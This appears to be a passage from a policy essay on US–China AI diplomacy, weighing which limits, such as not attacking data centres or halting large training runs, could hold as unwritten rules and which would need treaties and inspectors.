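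These talks have produced channels and general principles, but no limit that an outsider could test. In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, a column for the Chinese outlet Caixin, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2026) suggests that the talks should next cover what developers must do before they release a system. The dialogue also depends on the trade talks in which it takes place, and the tariff truce between the two countries runs only until 10 January 2027.

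### Which limits could do without a treaty?

The United States and China could keep an unwritten rule against bombing each other's data centres. Each would know within hours if the other broke it, and each already expects the other to treat an attack on its homeland as a grave matter. Human control over nuclear use needed a public statement to become a shared rule, but it can survive without inspectors as long as both governments want it for their own reasons.

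Restraint over sabotage and theft would probably be looser. Governments might tolerate spying, retaliate privately for damage and keep quiet about some breaches, as Washington did about the Soviet pilots in Korea. The 2015 promise suggests that a written rule can help for a time, especially when backed by the threat of sanctions, but doesn't make hidden conduct visible.

A halt to large training runs, or a rule that people must direct AI research, would need a detailed agreement and inspectors, because neither side could work out the terms or detect a breach on its own. Negotiators could also write exceptions for hospitals or safety research, which a tacit rule can't easily include.

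A small written measure could also support a tacit limit. Just as India and Pakistan exchange lists of nuclear installations, the United States and China could exchange lists of their largest data centres. Each would probably leave out its secret ones, but a country that attacked a listed centre couldn't claim that it hadn't known what it was hitting.
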